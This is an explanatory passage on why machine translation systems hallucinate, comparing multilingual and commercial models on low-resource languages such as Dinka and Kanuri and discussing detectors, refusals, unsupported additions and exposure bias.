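The medical model translated between two languages and was trained on about 1.1 million sentence pairs on one subject. Large multilingual models train on thousands of times as much text, which presumably includes leaflets, scripture and film dialogue. In widely used languages, few subjects can be as unfamiliar to them as scripture was to the medical model. But many languages are still unfamiliar to them, and an unfamiliar language seems to have much the same effect as an unfamiliar subject.

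### Rare languages instead of rare subjects

Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) counted natural hallucinations in three multilingual M2M-100 models of different sizes and in SMaLL-100, a small model distilled from the largest of them. The models translated Wikipedia sentences between English and 32 other languages. The table gives the average hallucination rate for translation directions grouped by how much training data exists for them.

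| Model | Parameters | Little data (16 directions) | Moderate data (38) | Plenty of data (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2M-100, small | 418 million | 15.2% | 0.254% | 0.025% |
| M2M-100, medium | 1.2 billion | 12.5% | 0.110% | 0.010% |
| M2M-100, large | 12 billion | 11.2% | 0.034% | 0% |
| SMaLL-100 | 330 million | 2.4% | 0.055% | 0.005% |

With plenty of data, hallucinations almost disappear. The test set has about 2,000 sentences, so a rate of 0.005% over ten directions amounts to one sentence. With little data, rates vary widely between languages. The large model's median rate there is only 2.2%, so a few directions with extremely high rates must account for most of the 11.2% average. A model nearly thirty times the size hallucinated 87% less with moderate data, but only about a quarter less with little data. Loops dominated where data was moderate or plentiful, while detached hallucinations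 were more common where it was scarce.

The smallest M2M-100 model hallucinated in 6.2% of its translations out of English, compared with 1.8% into English. Weak encoding of an unfamiliar source can't easily explain this, because English is presumably the source language these models saw most in training. They were trained much less on producing the other languages. A decoder trained on few sentences in a language such as Zulu has a prior based on a narrow set of texts, and has seen few examples of which Zulu words correspond to which English ones. Rates could be much higher when neither language was English. The medium model hallucinated in nearly half of its translations from Afrikaans to Zulu and from Romanian to Armenian.

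These counts depend on the detector. Guerreiro and colleagues mainly flagged a translation as detached if its source share, estimated with ALTI+, fell below a threshold they had set based on widely used languages. Source shares tend to be lower when translating out of English and for languages with little data, so the method may flag too many translations in those cases. It also can't independently confirm that the models neglect the source, because it selects translations for their low source share.

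In translation directions with little training data, all four models hallucinated slightly less on TICO, a collection of texts about COVID-19, than on Wikipedia. The large model's rates were 0.6% on TICO and 1.0% on Wikipedia, over a smaller set of languages than in the table. Guerreiro and colleagues suggest that domain shift matters less after training on billions of sentences from the web. This is plausible, but TICO is a weak test of it. Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026) report in *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* that 55% of TICO's test sentences also come from Wikipedia.

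SMaLL-100 is the smallest of the four models, but on language pairs with little data it hallucinated only about a fifth as often as the largest. It was trained on 100,000 sentence pairs per direction, whereas the M2M-100 models saw far more text in widely used languages. Its encoder has the usual 12 layers, but its decoder has only 3. Guerreiro and colleagues think this design makes the model rely more on the encoder, and its source shares were higher. A shallow decoder may also be a worse language model and so have a weaker prior. But they didn't vary the decoder and the training data separately, so either could explain the result. SMaLL-100's translations were less often detached from the source, but they weren't necessarily better.

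Guerreiro and colleagues also had other models retranslate the source sentences that had led to hallucinations. Models from the same family corrected detached hallucinations less often than loops. NLLB-200, a conventional multilingual model from another family, improved the translations much more. All of these models presumably learned by teacher forcing, so exposure bias can't explain why one family hallucinates on a sentence and the other doesn't. Differences in their training data can probably explain it.

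### What professional translators found

Professional translators labelled Dale and colleagues' HalOmi dataset, so its labels don't depend on an automatic detector. The translations come from the 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200. In each of the 18 language directions, at least 3% of the labelled translations contained a hallucination, and at least 1% were full hallucinations.

The natural rates are presumably lower, because Dale and colleagues used detectors to select many of the translations for labelling. They also added noisy text, such as comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, to provoke more errors in widely used languages. Because they blocked the model from repeating any run of four tokens, HalOmi is a poor guide to how common loops are.

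Comparisons within the collection are more useful. Hallucinations were more common for Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba than for the five widely used languages (Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Spanish), despite the noisy text. For the first three languages, translations out of English were worse than those into English, which matches the M2M-100 results. The reverse was true for the other five.

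One German source is a fragment, roughly "self-declared) only verified documents". The English translation was "It's just that I'm not sure what I'm saying." A fragment like this may give the decoder little information, while the English prior is strong, so the decoder could easily produce a common conversational sentence. This is the same kind of error as "Do not drive or use machines", except that the stock phrase comes from general English.

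### Hallucinations in Dinka and Kanuri

Bansal and colleagues tested seven commercial systems on TICO in 2026: Google Translate, Microsoft Translator, three GPT models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. TICO covers widely spoken languages as well as languages that aid organisations prioritised in the pandemic. The table gives BLEU scores for translation into English. Bansal and colleagues use the rule of thumb that translations scoring below 10 are almost useless, those scoring 10 to 19 make it hard to get the gist, and those scoring 30 or more are understandable.

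| Source language | Google Translate | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 48.4 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Nigerian Fulfulde | 26.4 | 17.8 | 21.3 |
| Kanuri | 24.5 | 12.3 | 12.3 |
| Dinka | 14.3 | 9.4 | 11.5 |

The GPT-5.4 column leaves out translations that OpenAI's content filter blocked, including 28% of those from Dinka. If the blocked translations are counted as blank, the score from Dinka is 5.4. No system scored above 5.4 when translating from English into Dinka or Kanuri.

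Bansal and colleagues read some of the language models' translations into English and found that hallucinations were prevalent for Dinka and Kanuri, but they didn't calculate a rate. Four evaluators each graded the same 42 Gemini translations from Dinka and gave between 38% and 60% of them the lowest grade, which covers hallucinations and other critical errors. The worst results were on medical conversations, where many outputs were entirely hallucinated. Many of these sentences are short, and a spoken question about symptoms may be unlike most of the Dinka or Kanuri text available for training, so the subject may still matter when the language is also unfamiliar.

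Some outputs resemble the medical model's. A Kanuri sentence said that Panama had made face masks compulsory outdoors, but Gemini's translation began "The Panama Papers revealed how the wealthy hide their assets". The model seems to have recognised one word and continued with a common phrase containing it, much as the medical model turned "Chinese" into "Chinese hamster ovary".

Many of the hallucinations had religious themes. Gemini translated a Dinka sentence about drive-in COVID tests and added that the people tested "were all remembered in prayer". Bansal and colleagues don't trace these themes to training data. One possible explanation is that religious texts make up much of the translated material available for such languages. The best guess for a model that can identify a sentence as Dinka but can't translate it would then be the kind of English usually paired with Dinka. If this inference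 is right, the failure is the same as the medical model's, except that the output is based on the sentence's language instead of its subject.

Some of the examples fit a biblical source less well than others. GPT-4o translated the Fulfulde for "since you have a fever" as "Prepare your mat, we are about to pray." A prayer mat suggests Islam, the religion of most Fulfulde speakers. GPT-5.4-mini began a translation from Lingala with "On the 19th day of the third month", which sounds like scripture, but months in Lingala are numbered, so this may be a literal translation of "March 19". A better test would compare the share of religious hallucinations across languages with different amounts of religious training text.

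These systems aren't the strongest available at the end of 2026, and Bansal and colleagues turned off GPT-5.4's reasoning to save time and money. When they tried GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning for translation into languages with little data, it was very slow and often returned nothing. The scores may therefore underestimate what the best current models can do with Dinka. Every system produced usable translations in widely used languages, so the scores give no reason to expect such failures there.

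### Refusals, additions and the wrong language

Language models can also fail by not translating at all. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to translate 62% of the Dinka sentences into English, usually with a message that it had no reliable knowledge of the language. Gemini returned blank output for 79% of the sentences to be translated into Kanuri. Conventional translation models rarely do either, because their training data contains almost no blank translations or refusals. For a reader who doesn't know Dinka, a refusal is much safer than a fluent translation unrelated to the source.

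Guerreiro and colleagues saw a similar difference in 2023, when they altered English sentences in the same ways as Xu and colleagues and had ChatGPT translate them. ChatGPT's average hallucination rate was 0.06% for languages with little data and 0.18% for those with moderate data, compared with 0.30% and 0.02% for the large M2M-100 model.

In many of its failures, ChatGPT wrote in the wrong language, added extra text or failed to translate, for example by explaining that an English sentence couldn't be translated into Vietnamese. None of the failures were loops, and most disappeared when the researchers sampled another translation. They left ChatGPT out of their count of natural hallucinations because ALTI+ needs access to a model's internal workings. Bansal and colleagues did find loops in newer language models, with GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 repeating strings when translating into Fulfulde.

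*Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, a 2026 study from the translation company Language Weaver, examines what language models add to otherwise good translations. One English sentence refers to "its nuclear and ballistic missile program", and a model's Dutch translation specifies that the program is North Korea's. The guess is reasonable, since much of the news about such programs concerns North Korea, but it could be wrong or politically sensitive. The model clearly used the source, and presumably drew on its prior to fill in a detail that the source left open.

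Additions of this kind are hard to separate from good translation. Human translators also add words to help their readers, for example by expanding "NSW" to "New South Wales" or translating "Al's was around the corner" as "Al's shop was around the corner". Annotators marked 22 of 197 Italian translations as containing small unsupported additions. A checker that looked for at least two consecutive words without a counterpart in the source found 17 of these, but also flagged 59 other translations. Only three of the false alarms were helpful additions by the strict definition. Many came from alignment errors or ordinary differences in wording.

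A language model may also fail to start the task it was given. *Finding the Translation Switch* studied the small language model Gemma-2-2B with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into thousands of features. The researchers looked for features that were active in most translation prompts and that pushed the network in a consistent direction, and changed the strength of these features while the model translated.

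Strengthening one feature lowered the hallucination rate from 19% to 10% for English to Chinese and from 42% to 29% for English to Arabic, even though the researchers had found the feature using only English–Chinese examples. Removing the most consistent features in one layer raised the English-to-Chinese rate by 48 percentage points. These rates include refusals, empty outputs and answers in the wrong language, so they aren't comparable with the medical model's 35%.

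The strengthened feature made the model more likely to write an introductory phrase such as "Translation:", which made an actual translation more likely. For Arabic, the frequency of these phrases rose from 46% to 77%. Reliance on the prefix had led the medical model from "Do" to the wrong sentence, but here it seems to have helped, because a good opening led the model to the right task.

Fine-tuning Gemma on 20,000 random English–Chinese sentence pairs lowered its hallucination rate from 19.2% to 3.6%. Fine-tuning it on good translations that only weakly activated the translation features lowered the rate to 0.9%. Ordinary fine-tuning uses teacher forcing, so the model presumably overcame most of these failures without being trained on its own outputs. Exposure bias is therefore unlikely to be their main cause, although it may have contributed to the ones that remained.

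### Why language models might depend less on a bad prefix

In a conventional decoder, the source and the prefix have separate attention weights. Most large language models have no separate encoder and process the instructions, the source and the prefix as a single sequence, with one set of attention weights. Ignoring the instructions, if attention were spread evenly, a 20-token source would get 80% of the weight after 5 translated tokens but only 50% after 20.

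In a decoder-only model, the source and the prefix compete directly for attention. This doesn't prove that language models use the source less, because attention isn't spread evenly in practice. Voita and colleagues found that a decoder-only translation model went through the same stages of training as a conventional one, which suggests that the design alone doesn't change much.

Broader training probably matters more. In the earlier invented example, "drive" was 600 times as probable as "listen" after "Do not", because the model had been trained only on medical leaflets. If training on general text made the two words equally probable, source evidence favoring "listen" by 20 to 1 would give it a 95% share instead of 3%. Broader training should also help the model extract stronger evidence from scripture. A version of Llama 2 trained on the Koran lost up to 40 BLEU points, which suggests that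 narrow fine-tuning can undo some of this protection.

Pretraining uses teacher forcing, since the model learns to predict the next word of existing text. But developers often then train a language model on its own outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, the model writes answers, and training favours those scored highly by a second model trained on people's preferences. This gives the model practice with its own prefixes and should reduce exposure bias. The effect on hallucination is less clear, and *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), which isn't about translation, describes it as still debated.

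None of the experiments on language models described above isolates exposure bias. ChatGPT differs from M2M-100 in its size, design, training data and later training, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. The preference training that almost eliminated ALMA's hallucinations comes closer because it used the model's own mistakes, but it also changed the loss.

Work on distilling conventional models has the same problem. Galiano-Jiménez and colleagues trained small students on translations that NLLB-200 produced by either beam search or random sampling. With 100,000 source sentences, ten sampled translations of each usually worked better than ten from beam search. With a million, sampling no longer had a consistent advantage. This fits their argument that beam search output reduces exposure bias. But they also found that the larger set already covered most of the vocabulary the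 student needed, so the extra variety from sampling was less useful and beam search's better quality could matter more. They consider training the student on its own prefixes promising, but it requires keeping both models in memory, and they didn't test it.

For a language such as Dinka, training on the model's own outputs may help little at first. If every translation the model samples is a hallucination, rewarding the best one can't teach the model what the source means. Saunders and colleagues suspected a similar problem when minimum risk training from scratch failed.
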